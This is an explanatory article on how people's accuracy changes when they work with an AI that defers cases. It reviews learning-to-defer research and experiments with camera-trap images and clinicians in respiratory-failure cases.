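# Does human judgement stay the same when people work with an AI? Evidence from experiments that changed what people were told

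## How are human-AI teams usually evaluated, and what does that assume about people?

In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system together make one decision about each case, such as a loan application, a chest X-ray or a card payment. Organisations build these teams hoping that people and machines make different mistakes, so that dividing the work sensibly produces better decisions than either would make alone. To test whether a team achieves this, researchers usually simulate it on a computer, combining the AI's answers with answers that people gave earlier, on their own. This method is sound only if people judge a case the same way with an AI involved as without one.

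People and AIs can divide the work in several ways. Often the AI advises. A loan officer, for example, sees a risk score next to an application and then decides, free to ignore the score. In other teams the AI defers, settling most cases alone and passing the rest to a person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement in online payment screening, where software handles most of the thousands of purchases a day and human fraud analysts review the hardest few, perhaps 5%. An AI can also defer on part of a case, as when a medical system gives its view on pneumonia and leaves heart failure to the doctor. In a third kind of team the person approves the AI's work. An email assistant drafts a reply, for example, but nothing is sent until the mailbox owner presses "send". Engineers speak of a human in the loop wherever a person must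 decide, review or approve before an AI's output takes effect. By this definition, the loan and email examples have a human in the loop, but the fraud example has one only for the purchases that reach an analyst.

Designers also choose what the person learns about the AI. The screen may show the deferral status (whether the AI deferred), a prediction message (the AI's own answer), both, or neither.

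### The selective prediction rule

Selective prediction is the general name for a scheme in which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Write x for a case, m(x) for the AI's answer and h(x) for the person's. The team's output, sp(x), is then

sp(x) = h(x) if the AI defers on x, and m(x) otherwise.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used this rule to sort pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that conservationists leave in the wild. Their AI gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. Scores near 0 or 1 indicate fairly high confidence, and the system defers to a person when the score falls between two thresholds. The researchers chose thresholds that maximised the combined accuracy of people and AI while limiting the share of pictures that people had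 to check. They settled on deferring about 1%, which sent 1,297 of some 150,000 test pictures to people. The thresholds did pick out pictures that the AI classifies poorly, as it was right on 57.7% of those it deferred, compared with 97.8% of those it kept.

In this notation, h depends only on x, so it cannot vary with the message on the screen, the pictures that came before, or how long the person has worked with the system.

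### How a retrospective simulation works

A retrospective simulation estimates a team's accuracy by combining the AI's outputs with answers people gave in an earlier session without the AI. For the camera-trap system, this works roughly as follows.

1. Take a large set of pictures for which the right answer is known. Here the right answer is the consensus of several volunteers.
2. Run the AI on every picture and store its score.
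3. Look up what an individual volunteer answered for the same picture, back when volunteers labelled the collection by eye.
4. Choose a pair of thresholds. Where the score falls outside them, copy the AI's answer into the team's column. Where it falls between them, copy the volunteer's old answer.
5. Compare the team's column with the right answers, then go back to step 4 with other thresholds and keep the best pair.

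On the previously labelled data that Bondi and colleagues used for tuning, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. A perfect rule for choosing between the two would have reached 99.4% on the same data.

The second act of copying, at step 4, relies on an assumption about behaviour. The volunteer who once looked at that patch of savanna knew nothing of any AI, but the simulation reuses the volunteer's answer in a situation where a machine has sorted the pictures and the screen may say that it deferred on this one. This is the fixed-behaviour assumption, that a person answers a case the same way with an AI involved as without one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) make the same point about medicine in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. A clinician who works without an AI is in a different workflow from one who reads that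 the AI has withheld its view, but most simulations treat the two as the same.

### What a change in human accuracy does to the total

Let d be the share of cases on which the AI defers. Then

system accuracy = (1 − d) × AI accuracy on kept cases + d × human accuracy on deferred cases.

A retrospective simulation uses old records to estimate the last term, human accuracy on deferred cases. If people respond to what the screen shows, that accuracy must be written as a function of the message s. A response function is the curve or table that gives human accuracy for each thing the AI might disclose. Under the fixed-behaviour assumption it is flat, meaning that accuracy is the same whatever the AI discloses.

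In Bondi and colleagues' later experiment with deferred pictures, people who saw nothing about the AI were right 58.4% of the time, and people who saw only the deferral status were right 61.9% of the time. Suppose the AI defers on 1% of cases (d = 1%) and is right on 97.8% of the rest. With the lower human figure, the team scores 0.99 × 97.8 + 0.01 × 58.4 = 97.406%. With the higher one, it scores 97.441%. The 3.5-point difference in human accuracy changes the team's score by 0.035 points, or roughly 50 pictures in a batch of 150,000. If the AI defers on 30% of cases, the same difference changes the score by 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 points, or nearly 1,600 pictures.

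The effect can matter even when d is small. At 1% deferral, people can't change the total much, so the total is a poor measure of whether asking them was worthwhile. The experiment used pictures chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. On deferred pictures, people without a message were 8.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI and people told the deferral status were 11.9 points more accurate, so one short message made the human contribution about 40% larger.

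Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, false negatives, which miss something that is present, and false positives, which report something that is absent. A message could reduce one kind and increase the other by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. In many settings, one kind is more serious than the other. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) weighted a missed metastasis twice as heavily as a false positive in one version of a breast cancer task.

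The assumed human accuracy does a second job, which is easier to overlook. It determines which cases the AI passes on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors cost the same, the best policy is to defer on x exactly when

P(M = Y | X = x) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | X = x),

where Y is the right answer and M is the person's. On the left is the person's chance of being right on such a case, and on the right is the chance that the most probable answer is correct, which is the best an AI could do. Suppose the AI is 80% sure of its answer and old records show people getting similar cases right 82% of the time. The rule defers. If the same people manage only 78% once they know that the AI has deferred, the case should have stayed with the AI, and no amount of care in estimating the AI's side will reveal that.

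When designers train the AI and the deferral policy together, the team's performance depends even more on people's judgement staying the same. In the breast cancer data of Wilder and colleagues, over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region holding just 10% of the slides. Joint training cut the AI's error rate in that region from 29% to zero, but made it worse on another group of slides, on which the pathologists had been almost perfect. This trade-off is good as long as the pathologists stay almost perfect on those slides, but if they get worse, the AI is a poor substitute because training has directed its limited capacity elsewhere. Leitão and colleagues raise a related worry that if fraud analysts become unavailable for a while, an AI trained to specialise in other cases cannot fill in for them.

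Even the ranking of rival methods can depend on how accurate people are assumed to be on the cases they are given. On one image-sorting test, Mozannar and Sontag report 96.29% system accuracy for their method and 95.09% for an older one that compares confidence scores. Their method deferred to a person on about 48% of the images, and the older one on about 21%. If people in a live team were 3.5 points less accurate than in the records, the first system would lose about 1.7 points and the second about 0.7, shrinking the lead from 1.2 points to roughly 0.2. A drop of a little over four points would reverse the order. Nobody has shown that such a drop would occur on that task, but the published lead assumes that it wouldn't, and papers in this field rarely state that assumption next to the result.

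### Where the assumption came from

This line of research began with a machine that could decline to answer, and it didn't specify who would handle the declined cases. C. K. Chow studied this "reject option" for character recognition in 1957. Later versions assign a fixed penalty to each rejection, and the designer looks for the best trade-off between errors and rejections. Human behaviour plays no part, because the analysis ends when the machine rejects a case.

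In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) extended this model into what they called learning to defer. They replaced the fixed penalty for passing a case on with the actual error of whoever decides next. Their example is a melanoma detector that is weak on non-pigmented tumours. If the doctor is even weaker on those, the detector should answer even when it is uncertain, but if the doctor is strong on them, it should pass the case on. They also showed that the earlier model is a special case in which the next decision-maker has the same error rate on everything. Learning to defer therefore accounts for human error, but it treats the human as a "fixed, unknown black-box".

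Madras and colleagues trained a second classifier to play the human in their experiments because real decision data were hard to obtain. In a task that involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend, this stand-in received a fact that the AI lacked and was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for the AI. To imitate an inconsistent human, they flipped 30% of the stand-in's answers for younger defendants. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm adapts to a given pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which was their question, but such a stand-in cannot react to being part of a team.

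Mozannar and Sontag used artificial experts too. One was perfect on some classes of picture and guessed on the others. For a more human expert, they used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty answers from online workers for each of 10,000 small photographs of things like cats and trucks. Drawing one of the fifty answers at random gave them an "average annotator" who was right about 95% of the time. Wilder and colleagues likewise used "logged human responses" instead of asking someone. The responses came from volunteers who classify galaxies for the Galaxy Zoo project and from a panel of pathologists reading slides under time pressure. These were real human judgements, errors included, which is a clear advance on a trained classifier, but people had made them without an AI.

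For teams in which the AI advises, old answers are less use, since the whole point is that the person sees the advice. One way round this is a theory of how a sensible person would behave. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give the person two options: accept the recommendation, or ignore it and solve the case. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving takes effort worth λ. Someone who solves a case is right with probability a. If the AI states confidence p, accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ, so a rational person accepts whenever

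p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

With a perfect but busy human (a = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1), the cut-off is 75% confidence. This person responds to the AI, unlike the person in a retrospective simulation. But their accuracy, a, is the same for easy and hard cases, and it doesn't change after they have read a recommendation and decided to set it aside. They also take the AI's stated confidence as exactly right. Bansal and colleagues state these assumptions and present their model as a first, simple setting.

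*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI should choose among several experts, and it still represents each expert as a column of recorded predictions. In one test, these predictions are again answers from CIFAR-10H. With five expert predictions available for each picture, the new method reaches 96.2% system accuracy, compared with 94.8% to 96.0% for the other deferral methods, and it defers less often than they do in nearly every matched run. Because the systems rely on people to different degrees, a modest change in human accuracy could erase gaps of that size. Some of the paper's experts are other computer models, and for those it is harmless to assume that answers stay fixed, because a classifier gives the same output regardless of who asks or why.

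### What speaks for simulating

Retrospective simulation is still a reasonable choice. Old answers can be reused for free, and three of the papers discussed here draw on the same CIFAR-10H labels, the latest of them six years after Mozannar and Sontag. Bondi and colleagues had to recruit 198 people and pay each of them £7 to compare four messages on one task, and Jabbour and colleagues needed 259 clinicians from nine US states. Simulations can also be repeated exactly and scaled to questions that no live study could cover. For five findings on chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag plotted how a team would perform at every level of deferral from none to all. With live participants, each point on those curves would need new readings from people who had not yet seen the X-rays.

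Safety is another argument for simulation, and perhaps the best one. Simulation can rule out clearly bad deferral rules before they affect any patient or defendant, and a rough estimate of human accuracy is enough for that.

The assumption may also be close to true in some settings. If cases arrive in a worker's queue without any explanation of where they came from, the worker has no message to react to. And when two designs pass the same share of cases to people, and people respond equally to both, any error in estimated human performance cancels out. A comparison of those designs can therefore be right even if the assumption is wrong, but a forecast of a live team's accuracy depends on the assumption holding.

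However, the method needs a human answer for every case that the AI might pass to a person, and a deferral system in use collects answers only for the cases it does pass on. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts never see the easy purchases, so a company that already uses such a system has no human record for most of its cases. Mozannar and Sontag suggest filling these gaps by predicting where the expert would err. Leitão and colleagues object that the existing answers come from cases on which the software was unsure, so a pattern learned from them may not hold for the rest.

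### How the assumption can fail

People change over time, with or without an AI. Analysts learn new fraud patterns, revise their opinion of the software, and get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also re-examined the records of CIFAR-10H, the standard set of human answers treated as fixed, and found nine workers who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session.

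A deferral policy can itself cause such change. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) object that most methods treat experts as "static oracles", and they model a person whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines as their workload grows. Only deferred cases add to that workload, so each deferral raises or lowers the person's accuracy on the next one. This method and that of Mou and colleagues both drop part of the assumption that human behaviour is fixed, but both are tested on simulated people, and neither models any effect of what the person knows about the AI.

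The selection of cases creates a separate problem. An analyst who once saw a random run of purchases now sees only the ones the software had difficulty with. A simulation uses the analyst's old answers to those same cases, but the analyst gave them with easy cases in between. The mix of right answers can shift as well. Around 70% of raw camera-trap pictures contain no animal, compared with about 54% (694 of 1,297) of those the AI passed on. People may well change how often they expect to find an animal, how fast they work and how patient they are. All of this could happen even if they saw no AI output and were never told about an AI.

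The message people see with a case may also change how they judge it. Someone who learns that the AI deferred may infer that the case is hard and look longer, or may lose confidence. If the AI's answer is shown, people may move towards it. Conformity is the resulting rise in agreement with the AI's answer. Psychologists use the term automation bias when people follow an automated system's output even when it is wrong. These reactions could raise or lower accuracy, but old answers can't reveal them because people gave those answers without seeing a message. To isolate the message's effect, an experimenter has to keep the deferred cases the same and vary only the message, as Bondi and colleagues did with their camera-trap pictures.

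## What happened when people were told that an AI had deferred?

People judged hard pictures more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred, but they lost most of that gain when they were also told the AI's own answer. Bondi and colleagues found this by showing people camera-trap pictures with four different messages. If what people knew about the AI had not affected their judgement, their accuracy would have been the same under all four messages, apart from chance.

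### The pictures

The pictures come from Snapshot Serengeti, a survey with 225 camera traps in Serengeti National Park, Tanzania. Heat and moving grass can trigger the cameras, just as wildlife does, so someone has to remove the empty pictures before anyone identifies species. Most pictures are easy, but the hard ones show a few specks on the horizon, an animal that blends into the grass, or an animal only partly in the frame.

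When Bondi and colleagues tuned the deferral thresholds, they gave equal weight to spotting animals and recognising empty pictures. Deferring more than 1% would have raised the expected accuracy further but taken more human time. At 1%, a person would check about 50 of the 5,000 pictures on a memory card, or about 1,000 from a month's 20 cards. The researchers estimate that this would take three hours at most, compared with 302 hours for checking every picture at ten seconds each. If easy pictures take one second each, as they also estimate, checking everything would take closer to 33 hours, which is still more than ten times as long.

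The AI was right on 57.7% of the pictures it deferred, only slightly better than the 53.5% someone would have scored by answering "no animal" every time.

### Eighty pictures and four messages

The researchers recruited 198 adults from the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Participants first learned about camera traps and read an example with an explanation. They then learned that an AI would help them and sometimes defer, and they practised with it on ten pictures, of which it got nine right. After describing the AI's strengths and weaknesses in their own words, they labelled 80 new pictures on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present".

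The AI had deferred on all 80, though nobody told the participants so. Each picture came with one of four messages:

- neither message, so that only the picture's number appeared;
- the deferral status only: "AI model deferred";
- the prediction only, for example "AI model predicts no animal present";
- both, for example "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present".

Every participant saw 20 pictures under each message and no picture twice. The researchers made four random allocations of pictures to messages, so that the result would not depend on one unlucky draw, and gave each participant one of them. About 50 people worked from each allocation, according to *Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*, a set of slides by the study's lead author, Bondi-Kelly.

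Of the 80 pictures, 40 contained an animal and 40 were empty, and the AI had classified half of each group correctly. This balance makes it easy to compare people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. However, the AI was right less often on these pictures than on deferred pictures in general.

### What changed

Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, or from 11.7 to 12.4 pictures right out of 20. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 5.3 points for this 3.5-point gain, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

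People were 60.4% accurate when they saw the deferral status and 57.4% accurate when they didn't, averaged over screens with and without a prediction. Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. These averages imply a score of about 59% with both the status and the prediction, and about 56.5% with the prediction only. The same people, judging the same 80 pictures, thus scored more than five points higher with the best screen than with the worst.

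Bondi and colleagues measured conformity by taking the share of people who agreed with the AI on a picture when they saw only its prediction, and subtracting the share who agreed when they saw neither message. The average was 0.08, meaning that about eight more people in a hundred gave the AI's answer when they could see it. Conformity was 0.116 where people were unsure of their own answer and 0.045 where they were confident. The researchers had expected this difference from earlier psychological work on joint decisions. Relying on the AI when in doubt lowered people's scores on these pictures, though relying on a second opinion in that situation is usually sensible.

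### Why the AI's answer made people less accurate

Bondi and colleagues attribute the drop to people and the AI tending to fail on the same pictures. Without any message, participants were right on about 66% of the pictures that the AI classified correctly and about 51% of those it got wrong. (The researchers say these figures cover both screens without a prediction, but they average to 58.4%, the score with neither message.) People's ratings also correlated modestly with the AI's scores, at r = 0.27. Correct predictions raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, since most people were already right without them. On the pictures the AI got wrong, people were already close to guessing, and seeing its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than chance.

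People moved to the AI's side at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Where the AI was right, about 34% of people's unaided answers disagreed with it, and a net 5.1 percentage points moved to its side, which is 15% of the answers that disagreed. Where the AI was wrong, about 51% disagreed and 8.7 points moved, or 17%. The researchers write that participants took up incorrect predictions more, but the difference in rates seems small. More answers moved where the AI was wrong mainly because more had disagreed with it to begin with, and on a yes-or-no question all of those were correct.

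A little algebra shows what this depends on. The AI's answer can only change the result where person and AI disagree. If the AI is right and the person wrong, giving way gains a correct answer, and in the reverse case it loses one. Let A be the AI's accuracy, H the person's unaided accuracy, and c the share of disagreements in which the person gives way. Cases that both get right count equally towards A and H, so the possible gains minus the possible losses come to A − H, and

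change in accuracy = c × (A − H).

With the AI's accuracy (A) at 50%, people's accuracy (H) at 58.4% and c at about 16%, the formula gives a loss of 1.3 points. The observed loss was 1.8 points when people saw only the prediction, compared with when they saw neither message. Most of the loss can therefore be explained without shared errors, by people moving towards the predictions of an AI that was less accurate than they were.

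Shared difficulty matters because c isn't constant, as people give way most when they are unsure. If they had been unsure mainly about pictures that the AI handled well, they would have given way mostly to correct answers, and the prediction could have helped even though the AI was weaker overall. On the Serengeti pictures, the AI struggled with the same specks on the horizon as people did, so their doubt was not a sign that the AI would do well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related danger in theory. A person who treats the AI's view as independent evidence, when it overlaps with their own, can decide worse with the AI than without it.

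How much human and AI errors overlap depends on the task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and those of an AI model in a set of AI-safety judgements, on subjects such as deceptive alignment and bias. The errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60. The published camera-trap figures imply about 0.16 on the same kind of measure, but they concern single answers, which are noisier than a committee's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that errors are positively correlated in forecasting too, and that prompting a language model to reason differently from people mostly failed to remove the overlap.

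Neither shared errors nor the formula explains the results for the screen with both messages, as a breakdown by whether the AI was right shows. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Message | All 80 pictures | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4 | 66 | 51 |
| Prediction only | about 56.5 | 71 | 42 |
| Deferral status only | 61.9 | about 73 | about 51 |
| Both | about 59 | about 67 | about 51 |

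Part of this table is reconstructed. Bondi and colleagues describe participants as performing at chance on the pictures the AI got wrong, except when they saw only the prediction. The last two rows are based on the assumption that accuracy on those pictures was the same whether participants saw the deferral status alone or both messages. The remaining figures follow from the published averages.

On this reading, wrong predictions lowered accuracy only when people hadn't been told that the AI had deferred. When they had been told, they seem to have stopped following the predictions. Yet they still scored about three points lower than when they saw the deferral status alone, and the loss was on pictures where the prediction was correct. Perhaps some people took "deferred, but predicts no animal" as a hint that there was one. The published statistics confirm that the two messages interacted.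 The F value, which measures how far an effect stands out from noise, was 54.8 for the test of whether the deferral status changed the separate effects of right and wrong predictions. It was 18.9 for the deferral status on its own and 9.1 for the prediction.

The benefit of telling people that the AI had deferred seems, from the table, to have come from pictures that the AI would have classified correctly by itself. People were still right only about half the time on the pictures that the AI would have got wrong, which are the reason for asking a person.

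### When the AI's answer would be worth showing

Whether to show the prediction depends on how often it is right. Suppose that a correct prediction always adds 5.1 points and a wrong one always takes away 8.7. If the AI is right on a share p of the deferred pictures, showing its answer breaks even when

5.1 × p = 8.7 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 0.63. This is a calculation from the published figures, and the researchers did not test it. Above 63% the prediction would help, and below it the prediction would hurt. In the balanced sample, with the AI right half the time, the loss is 1.8 points. At the AI's actual accuracy on deferred pictures, 57.7%, it shrinks to about 0.7 points.

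The 63% break-even point is a rough estimate. Each average used to calculate it comes from about 2,000 answers, and even if those answers were fully independent, sampling error alone would put the break-even point anywhere from about 47% to 79%. The experiment shows that the prediction did harm in a sample where the AI was no better than chance. But because the AI's 57.7% falls inside that range, the experiment can't show whether the prediction would harm people on an ordinary batch of deferred pictures.

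A designer can also change the AI's accuracy on deferred cases by adjusting the thresholds. *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024) describes an AI that the team behind the Serengeti survey later built to detect empty pictures. It was right on 96.0% of test pictures overall and on 99.5% of the roughly three-quarters where its confidence was at least 95%, which implies about 86% on the remaining quarter. If a scheme passed this whole quarter to people, the AI's accuracy on deferred pictures would be far above the 63% mark. But people would find many of those pictures easy, so the gains and losses measured on the hardest 1% would no longer apply. The formula's comparison between the AI's accuracy and people's accuracy on the pictures they receive would still apply.

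The survey team chose a different division of labour anyway. People still look at every set of pictures, but the AI reduces the number of votes needed. If the first two volunteers agree with the AI that a set is empty, it counts as empty. If one of them disagrees, three more people vote.

The balanced sample also affects the case for deferring. Participants who saw neither message beat the AI by 8.4 points, but only because the sample held the AI's accuracy to 50%. Reweighting their answers to match the AI's natural accuracy gives them about 59.6%, a lead of 1.9 points. Across the 1,297 deferred pictures, letting one such person decide would fix about 25 more errors than it introduced. For participants who saw the deferral status, the reconstructed figures give about 64%, or a net gain of about 75 pictures. The message could therefore matter more in practice than the raw scores suggest, because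 without it, asking a person barely improves accuracy.

### Did the message help, or did its absence hurt?

By the time participants saw the screen with neither message, they had read about the AI, practised with it and written down its strengths and weaknesses, so that condition isn't a true human-alone baseline. The experiment therefore compares the messages with one another. Comparing a live team's accuracy with what a retrospective simulation would have predicted would require the Snapshot Serengeti volunteers' accuracy on the same 80 pictures, which Bondi and colleagues don't report.

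A difference in the images would also have complicated such a comparison. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) explains that volunteers judged bursts of up to three photographs, taken within about a second, which they could switch between or play as a short animation. Participants in the experiment judged single pictures. A distant gazelle is easier to spot when it moves, so the volunteers' earlier answers may overstate what people can do with one still picture, whether or not an AI is involved.

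Everyone saw all four messages in one session, so people may also have drawn conclusions from a missing message. After reading "AI model deferred" on one picture, someone could reasonably assume that the AI had not deferred on the next picture if it had no notice, and that this picture was therefore easier. In fact the AI had deferred on both. People might then have looked less closely at the pictures without a notice, which would make the notice look more helpful than it was.

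In a parallel case from research on news headlines, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Explaining the labelling policy to participants does not remove this effect, according to a review of labelling research in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). The same review describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which believing that an AI had written a profile lowered trust only among people who thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.

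In a working deferral system, people may see only deferred pictures, each with the same notice. The notice would then not help them tell which pictures are hard. It might still remind them that the AI was unsure, or they might stop reading it after the first picture. An experiment could test this by giving each group its own message throughout and never mentioning an AI to one group.

The same problem affects the screen that showed only the prediction. Participants had practised with an AI that was right nine times out of ten. When they then saw a prediction without a deferral notice, they had good reason to think that the AI was confident, although it was at its least reliable. This misleading combination may explain some of the 8.7-point loss, and a system that disclosed its uncertainty might not cause it. In the table, wrong predictions appear to have done no damage when shown with a deferral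 notice, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Did people try harder?

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who read about the deferral inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. This is plausible, but they did not record how long people took, and they recommend doing so in future work. Participants received a flat fee, so they had no financial incentive to take extra care. A study by Jabbour and colleagues gives some support to the idea that people infer difficulty from a deferral. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty of their cases at an average of 1.17 without an AI and 1.27 when the AI withheld some of its predictions. These ratings do not measure how hard the clinicians worked.

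People could also have scored higher because they became more willing to report an animal, even if they looked no more closely. The earlier volunteers' mistakes were mostly on pictures that did contain an animal. If participants also leaned towards "no animal", a notice that made them suspect a hidden one would have raised their score on a set where half the pictures had animals. More effort should reduce both false negatives and false positives, while greater willingness to report an animal would reduce false negatives but add false positives. The published results give only overall accuracy for each message, so they don't show how much each contributed.

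The difference matters in practice for conservationists. Santoro, Gutiérrez‐Zapata and colleagues (2025) warn in *Essential tools but overlooked bias* that false detections and missed animals, especially among rare or nocturnal species, can substantially distort occupancy models, which estimate where a species lives.

### How far to trust the right answers

The volunteer consensus used as the right answer is least reliable on the kind of picture the AI deferred. Experts agreed with the consensus on 96.6% of the sets of pictures that Swanson and colleagues had them check, but all of those sets contained animals, so the check did not cover pictures that volunteers had called empty. Some volunteers who were unsure clicked "nothing here" instead of guessing a species, and a set was retired as blank if its first five answers were all "nothing here". In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying,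 and validating citizen science data*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) confirm that the consensus was less reliable where volunteers disagreed.

The bursts add another source of error, because all three photographs in a burst share one label, even if the animal has walked out of view by the third. Bondi and colleagues checked 400 random pictures and found only three labelled as containing an animal that wasn't visible. But the share is probably higher among pictures on which the AI and the label disagree, which made up half of the pictures in the experiment.

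Mistaken labels would make the AI and people appear to share errors. If the AI and most participants correctly saw an empty field, but the label said "zebra", they would all be marked wrong. Some of the apparent harm from "wrong" predictions would then come from people accepting correct ones. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because nearly half of the labels on those 40 pictures would have to be wrong for bad labels alone to lower people's accuracy from 66% to 51%.

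The study also used only 80 pictures. Its main statistical tests treat the 198 participants as a sample of people in general, but they don't treat the pictures as a sample of pictures in general. The results are therefore good evidence that new participants would respond similarly to the same pictures, weaker evidence about responses to different pictures, and weaker still about responses to X-rays or loan applications.

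Bondi and colleagues share this doubt. They write that the specific pattern, in which deferral status helps and the prediction hurts, is unlikely to hold across datasets, uses of AI or levels of expertise. As a small check on expertise, they gave the same survey to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures. Both did better when they saw the deferral status, but the two messages combined somewhat differently than they had for the Prolific participants. The researchers don't report the specialists' scores. Each specialist saw 20 pictures per message, so one picture would have changed a score by five percentage points, more than the whole effect of deferral status in the main experiment.

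## Do the results repeat with other tasks and with clinicians?

The benefit seen in the camera-trap study did not appear in the two experiments closest to it. Hospital clinicians who learned that an AI had withheld its view on a condition left that condition untreated more often than they had without the AI. People labelling photographs did equally well whether or not they knew that an AI had passed the photographs to them.

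### Clinicians and an AI that withholds some predictions

Jabbour and colleagues studied acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Three possible causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have any combination of them, or none. The researchers wrote descriptions of 45 real patients from their hospital, each with a medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the right answers came from at least four physicians who had reviewed the medical record and rated how likely each condition was to be a cause.

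Each of the 259 clinicians assessed nine of these patients online. They rated each condition from 0 to 100 and then chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD. They assessed the first three patients without AI. For the next six, they also saw scores from an AI, again from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw a deferral message in place of the scores most likely to mislead them.

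The researchers used hindsight to decide which scores to withhold. The AI made 135 predictions, covering three conditions in each of 45 patients, and they withheld 28 on which it was right only about 10% of the time. No working system could choose so well, but this let them study how people react to a deferral separately from how good the deferral rule is. The 28 predictions came from 23 patients, so the AI deferred on only one condition for most of these patients. A clinician might see scores for heart failure and COPD, with a deferral message for pneumonia.

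A clinician could easily take a deferral message to mean "no pneumonia". To prevent this, clinicians in the deferral group had to answer a question about what a deferral meant. The right answer was that the tool might or might not have classified the patient as having the condition, and that clinicians should make their own assessment.

The table shows clinicians' results, in percentages, on the 28 conditions with misleading predictions. For treatment, a false negative is a condition left untreated, and a false positive is a treatment for a condition the patient did not have.

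| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: accuracy | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Treatment: false positives | 40 | 55 | 41 |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31 | 41 | 42 |
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63 | 53 | 62 |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39 | 44 | 46 |

Misleading predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points and increased both unnecessary and missed treatments, all by statistically significant amounts. When a deferral message replaced those predictions, unnecessary treatments returned to their level without the AI, but missed treatments stayed high. The rise in missed treatments from 31% without the AI to 42% with the deferral message was statistically significant, while the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

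These two results are compatible. About half of the judgements concerned a condition that was present, so an 11-point rise in false negatives, with no change in false positives, should lower accuracy by five or six points, which is close to the observed drop. The study was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance, as its 95% confidence interval for accuracy under deferral runs from 40% to 69%. The interval is wide partly because the statistical model allows for some patients being harder than others, and the study included only 28 conditions.

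### How firm is the rise in missed treatments?

The preregistered primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy, and the researchers chose the sample size to detect changes in it. The first version of the paper led with diagnosis, but the main text of the 2026 revision reports treatment. Treatment matters because it is what reaches the patient, but the choice of outcome affects the result. Diagnostic accuracy was almost the same under deferral (62%) as without the AI (63%). Missed diagnoses rose by seven points and false alarms fell by seven, but neither change was significant.

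Of the table's six comparisons between deferral and no AI, only the one for missed treatments was statistically significant. If the six were independent and nothing had changed, at least one would reach significance about a quarter of the time. They aren't independent, and missed diagnoses moved in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely. Still, the rise in missed treatments needs to be replicated before we can treat it as settled.

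Everyone also assessed patients without AI first, so tiredness or familiarity with the survey could have contributed to the change. General tiredness is probably not the main cause, because on the 107 conditions where the AI was mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the deferral group. However, the AI's good predictions could have hidden some decline.

The deferral screen also showed scores for the other conditions, which the screen without AI did not, so the study measures the effect of the whole screen rather than of the message alone. To isolate the message's effect, the researchers would have needed another group for whom the tool left out the same scores without a message.

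### What the assumption would have got wrong

Even with the extra missed treatments, deferral gave the best overall result. Weighting the 107 good predictions and the 28 misleading ones by their numbers gives a treatment accuracy of about 73.1% without AI, 74.6% with every prediction shown, and 77.2% with deferral. (This is a calculation from the published figures.)

Suppose a hospital had made the fixed-behaviour assumption and expected clinicians to treat the deferred conditions as accurately as they had without the AI. It would have forecast an overall accuracy of 78.6% for the deferral scheme, which is only 1.4 points too high. But it would also have expected clinicians to miss 31% of the needed treatments on deferred conditions, when they actually missed 42%. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would hardly notice that it had underestimated the missed treatments.

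### Experience and difficulty

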